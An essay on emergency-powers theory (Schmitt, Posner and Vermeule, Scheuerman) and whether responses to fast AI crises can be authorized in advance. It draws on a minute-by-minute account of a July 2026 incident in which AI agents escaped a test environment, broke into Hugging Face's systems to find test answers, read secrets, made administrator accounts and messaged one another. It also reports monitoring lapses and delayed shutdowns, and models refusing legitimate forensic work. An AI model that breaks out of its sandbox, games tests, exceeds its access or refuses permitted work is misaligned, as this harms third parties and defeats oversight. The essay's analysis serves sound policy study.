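# AI crises faster than deliberation, and whether emergency responses can be authorized in advance

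## How fast an AI crisis can move, and who has time to respond

Emergency powers are legal authority to act in a crisis without the procedures that ordinary law requires. Governments have used them in wars, epidemics and financial panics, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether a constitution can set their terms in advance. Artificial intelligence makes the question more urgent, because an AI system can do in hours what would take a human attacker days or weeks, and few parliaments can meet, debate and vote that quickly. Either someone acts without waiting for the law, or lawmakers decide beforehand who should do what. The twentieth-century German jurist Carl Schmitt argued that lawmakers cannot do this, because nobody can foresee the gravest emergencies. How far his argument applies to AI depends partly on timing, for which there is now a well-documented case.

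### The July 2026 incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released (OpenAI, 2026). Both were taking a test of hacking skill, with their usual refusals turned down, and they went to Hugging Face to look for the answers. They ran as agents, which means that many copies of a model issued commands and acted on the results with no person directing the steps. METR, a research institute that reviewed the incident, counted roughly 700 agents attacking Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

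Signs of trouble came weeks earlier. Around 26 May, according to OpenAI's August technical report, a team inside the company saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal server, which responders took offline the next day and rebuilt. Testing resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents were on the open internet again.

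The intruders first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July and ran their first command on one at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face's security team cut their network access on Monday 13 July, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 that day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data.

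Agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure set off the company's alert at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. The two companies realized only then that they might be investigating the same event. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly a day later.

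The harm was small by the standard of a national emergency. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently connected with the test, according to the Hugging Face summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted. Few incidents of any kind leave a record with times to the minute, but this one did, and the record shows how the time was spent.

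### Where the time went

Responding to a crisis involves three intervals: from onset to detection, from detection to decision, and from decision to effect. In July 2026 the second was the shortest, though it is usually the one people mean when they say that AI moves too fast for law.

OpenAI took eleven and a half days to detect the agents' outside access, from the first instance on 8 July to the alert on 19 July. Hugging Face took more than two days from the first leak of data. Both companies had monitoring tools. According to noze, several layers of Hugging Face's security software produced signals, but nobody raised their priority, so nobody connected them while the attack was running. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that defences blocked many attempts over several days without anyone reacting. The attack also ran over a weekend. Hugging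 Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

It is debatable when OpenAI detected the problem. If the 27 June alert counts as detection, OpenAI knew of the problem before the July escape and spent three weeks on the wrong decision. OpenAI partly concedes this, writing that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But the staff probably saw the event without recognizing what kind of problem it was, a failure of judgment that a faster chain of command would not have fixed.

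The first shutdown came five hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, gained full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account for themselves. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began to stop the runs, they solved one of the test exercises. The agents' speed plainly mattered. But the responders worked for the company that owned the machines and could switch them off at will, so legislatures and courts had nothing to do with the delay. The responders presumably spent most of the five and a half hours finding out what was happening.

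The shutdown order then took ten days to take full effect, even though the company was looking for its own model on its own computers and no one was obstructing it. Responders deleted the agents' new administrator account at 00:55 on 20 July, more than seven hours after the shutdown began, and later that day they blocked the test from running at all. By 23 July they reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 29 July they found one more version of the model still running and shut it down.

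AI most clearly shortens the time it takes to do harm. Of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, 7,677 took place on 11 July, an average of about one every eleven seconds over the full day. The pace came from many agents working at once without breaks, though no single step was remarkably quick.

AI can also speed up the defenders' response. Hugging Face first noticed the compromise by using language models to sift its alerts. It then used them to reconstruct the attack from the logs, which it says took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help with the reconstruction, because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own hardware. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for security work only afterwards,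 too late to help the investigation. The investigators now advise other companies to have a model they can run themselves vetted and ready before an incident.

An attacker that tries everything makes a lot of noise, and Kaspersky allows that this could either expose the attack or hide the important signals. OpenAI found little evidence that these agents tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to the software that graded the test. A hostile operator would take more care to hide from people, so detection could take longer than it did in July.

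Any theory of emergency power is limited by what leaders know at the time. A president with unlimited discretion could not have done anything about OpenAI's agents on 10 July, because nobody had told him that anything was wrong. On 17 July he would have known about the attack but not who was behind it. It took a week from the end of the intrusion to find out whose agents they were. Bruce Schneier, the security expert, thought that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. In such a crisis, a leader who acted within the hour would have been guessing who was responsible.

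### Who could have acted in time

Possible responders differ in speed by many orders of magnitude. The table below gives a rough time for each responder, and the last column shows what the agents got done in about the same time.

| Responder | Usual time to act | The agents' progress in a comparable time |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Milliseconds | Less than one recorded action, on average |
| Duty engineer | Minutes | 26 minutes from the first leak of Hugging Face data to sharing stolen credentials with other agents |
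| Minister or president | Minutes to hours | Under four hours from the first command on a Hugging Face machine to full control of one |
| Legislature | Hours to weeks | About two and a half days for the whole intrusion into Hugging Face |
| Court | Days to months | Eleven and a half days from first outside access to OpenAI's alert |

Software is fast because it only compares a measurement with a limit. An engineer has to wake up, read the alert and believe it. A minister can respond only after someone like that engineer has understood the problem and the minister has been briefed. Legislatures can act quickly when they are sitting and agree. The US Congress voted to authorize military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A judge can issue a temporary order within a day, but only if somebody files a case, and a considered ruling takes far longer. The US Supreme Court moved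 quickly in the 1952 dispute over President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, and still took just under eight weeks to decide it.

The faster responders in the table generally have less authority. The bodies with the best claim to decide for a whole country are among the slowest. The fastest is a program, which has no authority of its own and can only carry out what someone decided earlier.

How much this matters depends on the kind of crisis. A *machine-speed crisis* is one whose harmful steps happen faster than the responsible people or bodies can deliberate about them. July's events suggest that cyberattacks belong in this category, and an AI system that copied itself to other computers would too. In January 2003, the internet worm Slammer infected most vulnerable machines within about ten minutes. A large AI model is far bigger than Slammer, but a one-terabyte file can still cross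 a ten-gigabit-per-second link in about a quarter of an hour, and a shutdown order at the original site would not stop the copy. Financial losses can mount as quickly. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes while its staff watched.

Other dangers from AI develop more slowly. In an afternoon, a model might give someone useful advice on making a pathogen, but growing it takes weeks or months of laboratory work. The loss of jobs, or a government's growing dependence on systems it cannot inspect, would take years. A legislature that fails to act on these dangers cannot blame a lack of time. Even the July incident was slow in part. Six weeks passed between the sightings in May and the escape on 8 July, and OpenAI later found that cheating had been rising over the training runs that produced the research model. There was time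 to write a rule in those weeks, but no one recognized that one was needed.

### What is in dispute

Schmitt used the term *exception* for a situation of extreme peril that existing legal norms do not cover. The related view, *decisionism*, holds that a legal order ultimately rests on someone's decision rather than on norms. If that is right, rules for AI emergencies will fail just when they are needed, and the question is who gets to decide without them.

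The alternative is a *pre-authorized response*, an emergency measure for which a law or agreement sets the conditions, content and responsible official before the crisis. Its *trigger* is the condition that must be met before the measure may or must begin. In an *automated response*, a technical system starts the measure as soon as the trigger is met, without a human order at that moment. A pre-authorized response need not be automated. For example, a standing instruction may let a duty engineer cut a network connection, but the connection stays up until the engineer acts.

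In its plans after the incident, OpenAI wrote that the behaviour of AI agents can take novel forms that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which is close to what Schmitt said of emergencies in general. The company still plans to write down a severity scale with triggers for escalation, and to specify clearly who may decide to pause or terminate a system. Proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act would put such measures into law. Whether they can work depends on four disputed points.

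1. Can anyone write the trigger in advance? A precise one may miss the crisis that actually comes. A loose one hands the matter back to whoever has to apply it, as happened with the on-call staff on 27 June.
2. Does speed require one person's discretion? A single decision-maker can act sooner than an assembly, but deputies with standing instructions may be as quick, and software is quicker than either.
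3. Do emergency clauses restrain power or invite its abuse? Powers that stand ready for a real AI attack are also at hand for a government that merely alleges one.
4. Who decides when the response is automatic? It might be the legislators who passed the rule, the engineers who chose the threshold, or whoever is able to override the machine once it has acted.

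## Schmitt's claim that the exception cannot be anticipated, and what speed adds to it

Carl Schmitt worked in emergency government before he theorized about it. From 1915 he served in Munich with the army staff that administered martial law, and he was still there in 1919 when radicals proclaimed a soviet republic and troops crushed it, according to Michael Hoelzl and Graham Ward's introduction to his *Dictatorship* (1921). After 1933 he sided with the Nazis, defended Hitler's killing of political opponents and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*. He made his argument about emergencies between 1919 and 1933, and many people who detest his politics still think it needs an answer.

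### The argument of 1922

*Political Theology* (1922) opens with a definition: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Schmitt's case for it runs in four steps.

1. Nobody can foresee the details of an emergency.
2. Nobody can say in advance what it will take to end one, so a law that lists the permitted measures may omit the one that turns out to matter.
3. Legal norms presuppose a normal situation. A rule about arrests or contracts assumes that courts sit, officials obey and most people carry on as usual. "There exists no norm that is applicable to chaos," Schmitt wrote.
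4. So someone must decide, with no norm to supply the answer, both whether there is an extreme emergency and what to do to end it.

In Schmitt's view, a constitution can at most indicate who may act in an exception. Whoever then acts free of checks and controls is the sovereign, and also decides when conditions are normal again.

Steps 1 and 2 move too quickly from the claim that the details of an emergency cannot be foreseen to the claim that its kind cannot be. A fire brigade cannot foresee which house will burn, but it knows that some house will, and it can keep hoses ready. Schmitt's answer is that a house fire is not an exception. He wrote that not every police measure or emergency decree is one. An exception requires unlimited authority and the suspension of the whole existing order. By that standard, the July 2026 incident was far from an exception, since both companies ended it with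 the ordinary powers of people who run their own computers.

This restriction makes the argument harder to refute, but it also makes it apply to fewer cases. Whenever a rule written beforehand is enough to handle an AI crisis, a follower of Schmitt can say that the crisis was not an exception. The claim that nobody can anticipate the exception is then close to true by definition, and we can't use it to estimate how many AI crises will be exceptions.

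The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another objection. Legal systems contain rules about who may decide as well as rules about what to do, so they can give a final answer in a disputed case without a sovereign above the law. Schmitt's implied reply relies on step 3, that a rule about who decides is also useless once the institutions have stopped working. This is a fair point about civil war but a weaker one about most of the AI crises now in view. The July agents did not stop a court from sitting or an official from obeying orders, though an attack that took down a country's communications for a week might.

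Schmitt also conceded that legislators can make the question of sovereignty seem less significant by dividing control over emergency powers, setting time limits, or listing what the powers include. He insisted only that these devices could not eliminate the question. A rule that handles nine AI emergencies in ten is therefore still worth having, even though it leaves the question of sovereignty open in the tenth.

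### Commissarial and sovereign dictatorship

In *Dictatorship*, a year earlier, Schmitt had distinguished two forms of emergency rule. A *commissarial* dictator holds delegated power for a limited time and uses it to defend the existing constitution. The model was the dictator of the Roman republic. A *sovereign* dictator sets the constitution aside and makes a new one in the name of the people, as the governments of the French Revolution did. Schmitt classed the German president's emergency powers as commissarial because the president could suspend the constitution but not abolish it.

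A pre-authorized response looks much like a commission of this kind. Someone else grants the power for a stated purpose, and the ordinary rules return when it lapses. But the Roman dictator could use force outside the law more or less as he saw fit, whereas a pre-authorized response also limits what the official may do. For example, an order might let a regulator disconnect a data centre for 72 hours and do nothing else.

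During the war Schmitt had separated laws, which lay down general rules, from the "measures" that a crisis demands. In his terms, a pre-authorized response is a measure that lawmakers write as though it were a law. He accepted that a constitution could name the responsible person beforehand, and his Roman example shows that it could also set an end date for that person's power. But he denied that it could define the emergency or list the remedies in advance.

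### Novelty is not speed

None of the four steps involves time. They concern what lawmakers can know, and they would hold equally for an emergency lasting two years or two minutes. Schmitt's treatment of Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century French theorist of sovereignty, supports this reading. Bodin thought it absurd that a prince should have to consult a senate or the people before suspending a law in an emergency. The reason Schmitt reports is that a prince who needed their consent would no longer be sovereign, not that senates are slow. Schmitt mentions "urgent necessity" in passing, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

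The argument from speed has a different origin. John Locke justified acting without law with the example of pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire next door from spreading. In *President Trump's 'Get it Done Faster' Emergency* (Verfassungsblog, 2019), the American political theorist William Scheuerman finds two claims in this tradition: that emergencies move fast, and that only a single executive can respond fast enough. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule still rely on both. According to an essay in the New Statesman, democracies have most often justified dictatorial emergency powers by the need for speed. Yet Locke's fire is urgent but not novel, and a town council could easily write a rule for it in advance.

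The table below crosses the two properties, with one AI example for each combination.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | AI displaces office workers over several years. Legislatures can debate and pass ordinary laws. | AI agents use stolen passwords to spread through a company's network. Lawmakers can authorize a disconnection beforehand. |
| Novel | Agents begin leaving messages for one another, as OpenAI's did in May. Lawmakers can write new rules once somebody recognizes the problem. | Agents from several companies, each working normally, interact in a way that halts a country's payments within minutes. No rule fits, and there is no time to write one. |

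When a crisis is novel but slow, Schmitt may be right that nobody foresaw it, but the "someone" who must decide can be a parliament that meets, hears evidence and legislates. When a crisis is fast but foreseeable, the rules should be written in advance, because there will be no time to deliberate once it starts. Neither remedy works for a crisis that is both fast and novel. Speed therefore strengthens Schmitt's argument by removing the option of making law during the emergency, which his premises of 1922 had left open.

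The share of AI crises that will be both fast and novel is hard to say, but it is probably smaller than it looks, because a crisis with a novel cause can have a familiar remedy. Hugging Face cut off the agents before it knew whose they were, and the same step would have worked against a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Step 2 of Schmitt's argument fails for cases like this one, because anybody could have described the remedy in advance even though nobody could have described the attack.

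The remedy is less obvious when disconnecting the model also does harm. If a hospital depends on the misbehaving model, cutting the connection may endanger patients, and someone has to weigh that risk at the time. A rule could exempt hospitals, but only if its drafters knew which ones used the model and for what. In the payments example, stopping every agent might do as much damage as the fault itself. Schmitt's second step remains persuasive in such cases, and a rule that named the responsible official but left them some choice of means would be close to his commissarial dictatorship.

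Crises also move from one part of the table to another. Before July, few companies had a procedure for agents that break out of a test and into someone else's servers, but any company that still lacks one is now negligent.

### When no person is quick enough

The speed of a crisis supports Schmitt's argument only up to a point. His sovereign has to judge that an emergency exists and then choose how to end it, and both take time. A well-informed president could in principle do both against agents that needed nearly four hours to gain full control of a machine, but neither a dictator nor a parliament can do so against software that acts in milliseconds.

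The French theorist Paul Virilio made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Speed and Politics* (1977). By his figures, the superpowers' warning time for an attack fell from fifteen minutes in 1962 to ten minutes for ballistic missiles and two for weapons launched from satellites in 1972. With so little time, he argued, a supreme commander might have to let the lowest level of the defence system fire interceptors without asking, and so give up supremacy. If warning fell below a minute, automation would abolish the head of state's power to reflect and decide. Virilio read the arms agreement that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1972 as an attempt to keep that power in human hands. If he was right, governments can agree to slow the danger down instead of speeding up or automating their decisions.

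Johanna Jacques (2016) argues in *Law, Decision, Necessity* that a decision in Schmitt's sense has to be free, and that necessity leaves nothing to decide. When circumstances dictate a single course, a person reacts rather than decides. She distinguishes needing to make some decision, which an emergency may well require, from needing to make one decision in particular. Jacques writes about war, not software, but the distinction fits a leader who has ten seconds and one button. Pressing it might be right, but it would be a reflex, and Schmitt's theory gives no reason to leave that reflex to a head of state.

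A decisionist can reply that the decision has only moved to whoever set up the system, since someone chose what it would measure and what it would do. Virilio quotes Andrew Stratton's similar remark that automation shifts the possibility of human error from the moment of action to the moment of design. This reply preserves decisionism but gives up step 1, the claim that the exception cannot be anticipated, because a designer can decide a case in advance only by anticipating it, at least in outline.

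### Law that falls behind

Schmitt did not write about speed in 1922, but he did later. *The Economic State of Emergency* (Scheuerman, 2000) traces his attempts from the 1930s onwards to explain why democracies kept giving their executives emergency powers over the economy. Schmitt argued that liberal legal systems separate making a general rule from applying it. Legislators base the rule on past experience, and he thought judges and officials always apply it too late, because the economy has since changed. By 1950 he was writing of a "motorized" lawmaker. Governments had to regulate ever faster, and did so by delegating power to the executive.

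Scheuerman thinks Schmitt described this well but explained it badly. Schmitt blamed legal positivism, and above all his rival Hans Kelsen. Legal positivism is the doctrine that a law's validity depends on its proper enactment and not on its moral merit. Scheuerman doubts that positivism was ever so influential, and he distrusts attempts to deduce what governments do from contradictions in a legal theory. Drawing on the geographer David Harvey, he offers an economic explanation. Firms profit by producing and selling faster than their rivals, so business speeds up, and legislatures that cannot keep pace hand their work to the executive branch.

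The remedy for the delay depends on its cause. If liberal legal thought caused it, the remedy might be to abandon that thought. In 1935 Schmitt praised the Nazi state for doing so, because it had closed the gap between making and applying law by treating Hitler's will as law. Scheuerman observes that Schmitt produced no evidence that Hitler had the wisdom to manage an economy. Shortening the delay does not improve the decision. If technology and competition caused the delay, a government can keep liberal law and change how often it revises the rules.

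Revision matters because AI brings more than one kind of acceleration. Scheuerman's *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002) borrows the sociologist Hartmut Rosa's distinction between faster technical processes, faster social change, and a faster tempo of everyday life. Faster processes produce machine-speed crises, and faster change makes rules go out of date, so a trigger written for this year's models may not fit next year's. The faster AI develops, the more of its crises will be novel when they arrive, so the rows and columns of the table are not independent.

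Scheuerman thinks that institutions can adapt, and he questions the old contrast between slow assemblies and quick executives. That contrast dates from a time when representatives had to travel far to meet and news could take weeks or months to arrive. Large groups can now exchange views almost instantly, though he admits that they may not reason well at that pace. A modern executive is a collection of agencies that often compete, and even dictatorships can be slow at simple tasks. He offers these points as reasons to rethink the contrast, not as measurements, and he says that empirical research is still needed to establish whether acceleration has enlarged executive power.

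Scheuerman discusses a proposal by the political theorist Andrew Arato to make the parts of the United States constitution that deal with political institutions easier to amend, while protecting basic rights and the independence of judges from easy change. An AI emergency law could stay current in the same way, with technical thresholds that a legislature can revise quickly and firmer limits on who may act and for how long. Scheuerman warns that when amendment is easy, lawmakers fill the text with detailed provisions that soon become obsolete. The thresholds would therefore need regular review. No parliament can do this in the fifteen minutes it may take to copy a model, but it could easily do it every few months.

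## The case that legislatures cannot bind executives in fast crises

A parliament could review its AI thresholds every few months, but Posner and Vermeule's *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009) gives reasons to doubt that it would. They compared how the United States government handled the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. In both cases, they argue, Congress and the courts handed power to the president and federal agencies because they had no practical alternative. If this holds generally, a law that sets the terms of an AI emergency in advance will probably never pass, and it will not bind the executive if it does.

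### Two pictures of crisis government

Most American legal academics, they say, start from what they call the Madisonian view, named after James Madison, who helped draft the US constitution. On this view, the executive may act only after Congress has publicly debated and authorized the action, and courts then review what the executive does. If there is no time at all, the executive may act until Congress can meet, and must then ask Congress to approve what it did.

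On the rival view, the executive acts first and keeps making the main choices, Congress adjusts the response at the margins, and judges get involved only after the crisis is over. Posner and Vermeule call this view Schmittian, but *neo-Schmittian* is a better name, because they keep Schmitt's observation that legislatures and courts "come too late" but leave aside most of what he wrote about norms and sovereignty. Their claim is about what politicians and judges are able and willing to do, so evidence can count against it.

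They also say Congress would have refuted their argument if it had rejected the 2008 rescue outright, or bought the troubled assets itself through its committees. It would also have done so if, after 2001, it had passed a law restricting the president in future security emergencies, such as the emergency constitution that the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004.

### Why legislatures come too late

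Before a crisis, legislators cannot tell who will gain or lose from an emergency law. That should make them fair-minded, but it also means no group has much reason to push for the law, so legislators turn to bills with active supporters. Once the crisis begins, everybody wants action, but an assembly with hundreds of members, two chambers and many committees is too slow to direct the response.

The first half of this dilemma goes beyond Schmitt's 1922 argument that lawmakers cannot foresee the exception. Posner and Vermeule say that even if rules could anticipate every event perfectly, legislators would often lack the incentive to pass them. Experts warned for years about al Qaeda and the market in risky mortgages but could not persuade elected officials to spend much on either danger. This claim is harder for supporters of AI emergency laws to answer than Schmitt's, because showing that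 the kind of emergency is foreseeable does not rebut it.

Public outrage sometimes supplies the missing motive. After Watergate, Congress passed several laws to restrain presidents, including the War Powers Resolution of 1973 and the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Then the outrage faded, new issues split the coalitions behind the laws, and Congress lost the will to enforce them. Mortenson (2014) concedes the point in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*, a hostile review of a later book by the same two authors. He cites President Clinton's bombing of Kosovo and President Obama's use of force in Libya, when the War Powers Resolution had much less effect than its drafters intended.

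So when a crisis comes, officials make do with old laws. Franklin Roosevelt regulated the banks in 1933 under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, rescued the insurer AIG under a Depression-era law that allowed emergency loans to businesses other than banks. The law allowed only loans, but the rescue was in substance a purchase. The Federal Reserve offered AIG $85 billion, arranged for a trust to hold 79.9 per cent of the shares for the Treasury, and replaced the chief executive.

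### What Congress gave in 2001 and 2008

In the next stage the executive asks for new powers. President Bush signed the authorization for military force on 18 September 2001, and the Patriot Act, which widened powers of search and surveillance, followed on 26 October. On 19 September 2008 the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, sent Congress a rescue bill that asked for about $700 billion. On 29 September the House rejected an expanded version by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones index fell 778 points. On 1 October the Senate passed another version with unrelated tax breaks to win over doubters, and the House accepted it two days later.

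| Law | What the administration wanted | What Congress changed | What the executive still gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force authorization, 2001 | Force against those behind the attacks, and power to pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression | Confined the force to those responsible and anyone harbouring them | Clear authority for a war in Afghanistan |
| Patriot Act, 2001 | Power to detain foreigners indefinitely on security grounds, without judicial review | Cut detention to seven days, added judicial review, and set expiry dates for many of the disputed powers | Wider powers over searches, surveillance and terrorist finance |
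| Rescue act, 2008 | $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, with no judicial review | Added limited review and oversight bodies, and released the money in stages | The money, and power to buy almost any security |

Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, had already traced the bargaining over the first two laws and concluded that the executive got substantially less than it asked for. Minutes before the vote to authorize force, Senate leaders refused to add the words "in the United States", which would have let the president use the military against terrorism at home. The Republican-controlled House Judiciary Committee refused to take up the Republican administration's first draft of the Patriot Act. In Britain, the House of Commons likewise defeated the Blair government's attempt to extend the detention of terrorism suspects from 14 days to 90 in November 2005,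 four months after the London bombings.

These findings seem to contradict the 2009 article, but the difference is mostly in the baseline. Congress did well measured against what the executive requested, but badly measured against the law just before the crisis. The two authors say that the executive asks to take three steps forward and Congress lets it take two. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about what should count as a win in these contests. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (Huq 2012), also a review of the two authors' later book, notes that nobody has settled this.

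Congress can ordinarily defeat a proposal by doing nothing, but the public won't accept inaction in a crisis, and the executive's plan is the obvious one to vote on because it already exists. Rejecting that plan can also make the crisis worse. When the House voted down the financial bailout in 2008, investors began to fear that the government could not agree on any policy, and this became a second crisis.

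The vote also did not settle what the Treasury would do. Paulson had asked for money to buy mortgage-related assets but used it to buy shares in banks. When Congress failed to pass a bill to help the carmakers, the Treasury paid for their rescue out of the same fund. It relied on the act's definition of "financial institution", which was "any institution" followed by a list of examples.

### Black holes and grey holes

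Vermeule's *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009) describes two gaps of this kind. In a legal *black hole*, a statute or court exempts the executive from legal limits altogether. For example, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them, has exceptions for military functions. In a *grey hole*, the limits exist on paper but are so flexible that judges can apply them without restraining anyone. The same act requires courts to strike down "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions, but judges can make that test as strict or as gentle as they like. Vermeule thinks both kinds of hole are inevitable.

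Judges have reasons to defer to the executive in a crisis. They know less than officials do, and they do not want the blame if something goes wrong. They also cannot rule until somebody sues, and by then the measure has usually worked or failed. The Supreme Court did not decide on the merits a case about the president's counterterrorism powers until 2004, and its main rulings against the administration came in 2006 and 2008.

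The law professor David Cole regards the delay as an advantage. In *Judging the Next Emergency* (2003), he argues that judges have more perspective on emergency measures after the event. He also thinks courts are often the only protection for the people those measures harm, because Congress tends to go along with the executive. Posner and Vermeule, who cite the paper as a statement of the view they reject, reply that the public takes little notice of these later rulings and that the rulings have little force in the next crisis. Cole's argument may be stronger for AI than for terrorism. AI incidents are likely to be frequent and similar, so officials would know from a ruling on the first disconnection order what they could do in the second.

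Vermeule argued that holes in the rule of law are inevitable, and called the hope of bringing all administrative action under it a "hopeless fantasy". Criddle (2010), in *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, argues that the holes can be mended. For AI, legislative drafters can do some of this by authorizing specific actions. A law that allows "necessary measures" against a dangerous system creates a grey hole, where legal limits exist but barely constrain the executive. A law that allows a 72-hour disconnection of a named facility creates a much smaller one.

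Vermeule also claimed that lower federal courts became more deferential to the government after 9/11. Epstein tested this claim in *Administrative Law Consequentialism*, using Freedom of Information Act disputes in which the government had refused to release documents because they were classified. He counted a ruling as deferential only if the government won completely. Using a statistical model, he found no significant effect of the attacks on the chance of a complete government win.

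Epstein's claim that this is substantial evidence against the prediction is too strong. The test could have missed a real change. It also doesn't measure the level of deference, so judges who deferred before 2001 and continued to defer afterwards would produce the same result. Disputes over documents are also an imperfect guide, since a judge takes less risk by ordering the release of a file than by halting an emergency measure.

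The Covid-19 pandemic is a harder case for the neo-Schmittians, because the Supreme Court did not defer to the executive. *Major Questions in Crisis Governance* (Le, 2024) describes how the Court blocked a national ban on evictions in 2021 and, in 2022, a rule requiring large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested weekly. The Court relied on the *major questions doctrine*, which bars an agency from deciding matters of vast economic and political significance without clear authorization from Congress. A neo-Schmittian could answer that both rulings came more than a year into the pandemic, when the first alarm had passed, but the virus was still spreading fast.

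### What does restrain an executive

Posner and Vermeule think the restraint on presidents comes from politics, because a president who lacks popularity and credibility loses freedom of action. George W. Bush's approval rating rose above 80 per cent after 9/11, and his administration claimed inherent constitutional powers and defied statutes on surveillance and torture. By September 2008 his rating was in the 30s, and the administration made no constitutional claims and went to Congress for authority. Posner and Vermeule considered differences in the law, the size of the threat and the level of public fear as explanations for the contrast, and found each inadequate. They admit that two crises are not many to generalize from.

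Huq thinks they give up on law too quickly. On 25 September 2008, officials told a chaotic White House meeting that the Federal Reserve had reached the limits of its legal authority. Afterwards, Paulson went down on one knee before Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, and begged for Congress to act, which he would not have needed to do if he could have ignored the law. Huq thinks law and politics work together, most visibly over money. Federal officials who spend beyond what Congress has appropriated can face criminal penalties, and Congress stopped President Obama from emptying the Guantánamo Bay prison by forbidding him to spend money on moving the detainees.

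Mortenson adds that officials often obey the law because they care about it. His strongest example is Jack Goldsmith, who ran the Justice Department office that advises the executive on what is legal. For months Goldsmith looked for a lawful basis for a counterterrorism programme that the White House badly wanted, and did not find one. A senior official told him that he would have the blood of a hundred thousand people on his hands after the next attack. Mortenson also disputes the claim that courts are weak. After the Supreme Court's ruling of 2008, Guantánamo detainees won more than half of their court challenges, and by 2012 the government had released over 80 per cent of the winners. According to Huq, the two authors calculate that court orders account for under 4 per cent of all releases from the prison. Mortenson replies that many other detainees probably went free because the government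 expected to lose in court.

Huq and Mortenson show that law matters to executives, but many of their examples took months or years. Huq points out that the 1978 law on foreign intelligence surveillance worked well at least until 2001, which is only partly reassuring because the emergency came that year. Goldsmith's story is more useful for fast crises. A government lawyer who is already in the room is the only legal check that can operate within an hour, and only if the law is clear enough to read quickly.

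### An AI crisis that lasts an hour

Within an hour of learning about a dangerous AI system, a president could order federal agencies to disconnect their own computers from it and call the company that runs it. If the company agreed, its engineers would shut the system down. If it refused, the president's lawyers would search old statutes for authority, as officials did in 2008. One candidate is section 706 of the Communications Act, which Congress amended in 1942 to let a president close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. Another is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, but it concerns threats that come largely from abroad, and the agents of July 2026 came from an American company.

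A president could also seize the data centre first and argue about the legality later, as Truman did with the steel mills. Truman eventually lost in court, but a seizure lasting one afternoon would be over before a judge could rule on it. The neo-Schmittians are plainly right on this point.

The argument for executive discretion is that the executive knows more than Congress and can move faster, which was probably true in 2001 and 2008. In July 2026 the people who knew most worked for OpenAI and Hugging Face, and a president would have had to wait for them to work out what was going on. In the first few hours of such a crisis, the executive is nearly as late as Congress, so giving it more discretion would not help much. The useful decisions are those that the company's engineers can carry out at once, under rules that already exist.

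Speed also deprives Congress of its bargaining power. Congress could extract concessions in 2001 and 2008 because the administration wanted something from it and was in more of a hurry than legislators were. Disconnecting a data centre costs the Treasury almost nothing and can be over before a vote. Some legislatures can meet in time for a crisis that lasts a night, as South Korea's did in December 2024 when it voted down martial law, but none can meet in time for one that lasts an hour. Legislators who want to attach conditions to such a power have to do so before the crisis.

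### Whether a law passed beforehand escapes the objection

The objection that legislatures move too slowly does not apply to a law already in force, though legislators still need a motive to pass one. The neo-Schmittians themselves accept that outrage can move a legislature to act, and AI incidents may provoke it repeatedly. Terrorist attacks on the scale of 9/11 are rare, whereas several AI companies disclosed break-ins by their own models in a single summer. A small incident can give a legislature the motive to pass a law that will be in force if a large one occurs.

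The laws that failed after Watergate mostly told presidents not to do things that presidents believed they could already do. A pre-authorized response also gives the executive a power it wants and that nobody can dispute. This is valuable after the Covid rulings, because a court may well block an agency that improvises under an old statute. Companies would benefit too, since a firm that shuts off its customers on a legally doubtful order may have to defend that in court. Le objects that Congress cannot write specific instructions for emergencies it has not seen. But public health officials had expected a pandemic for decades, and lawmakers could have decided in advance whether an agency could suspend evictions during one, though they lacked the motive to do so more than they lacked foresight.

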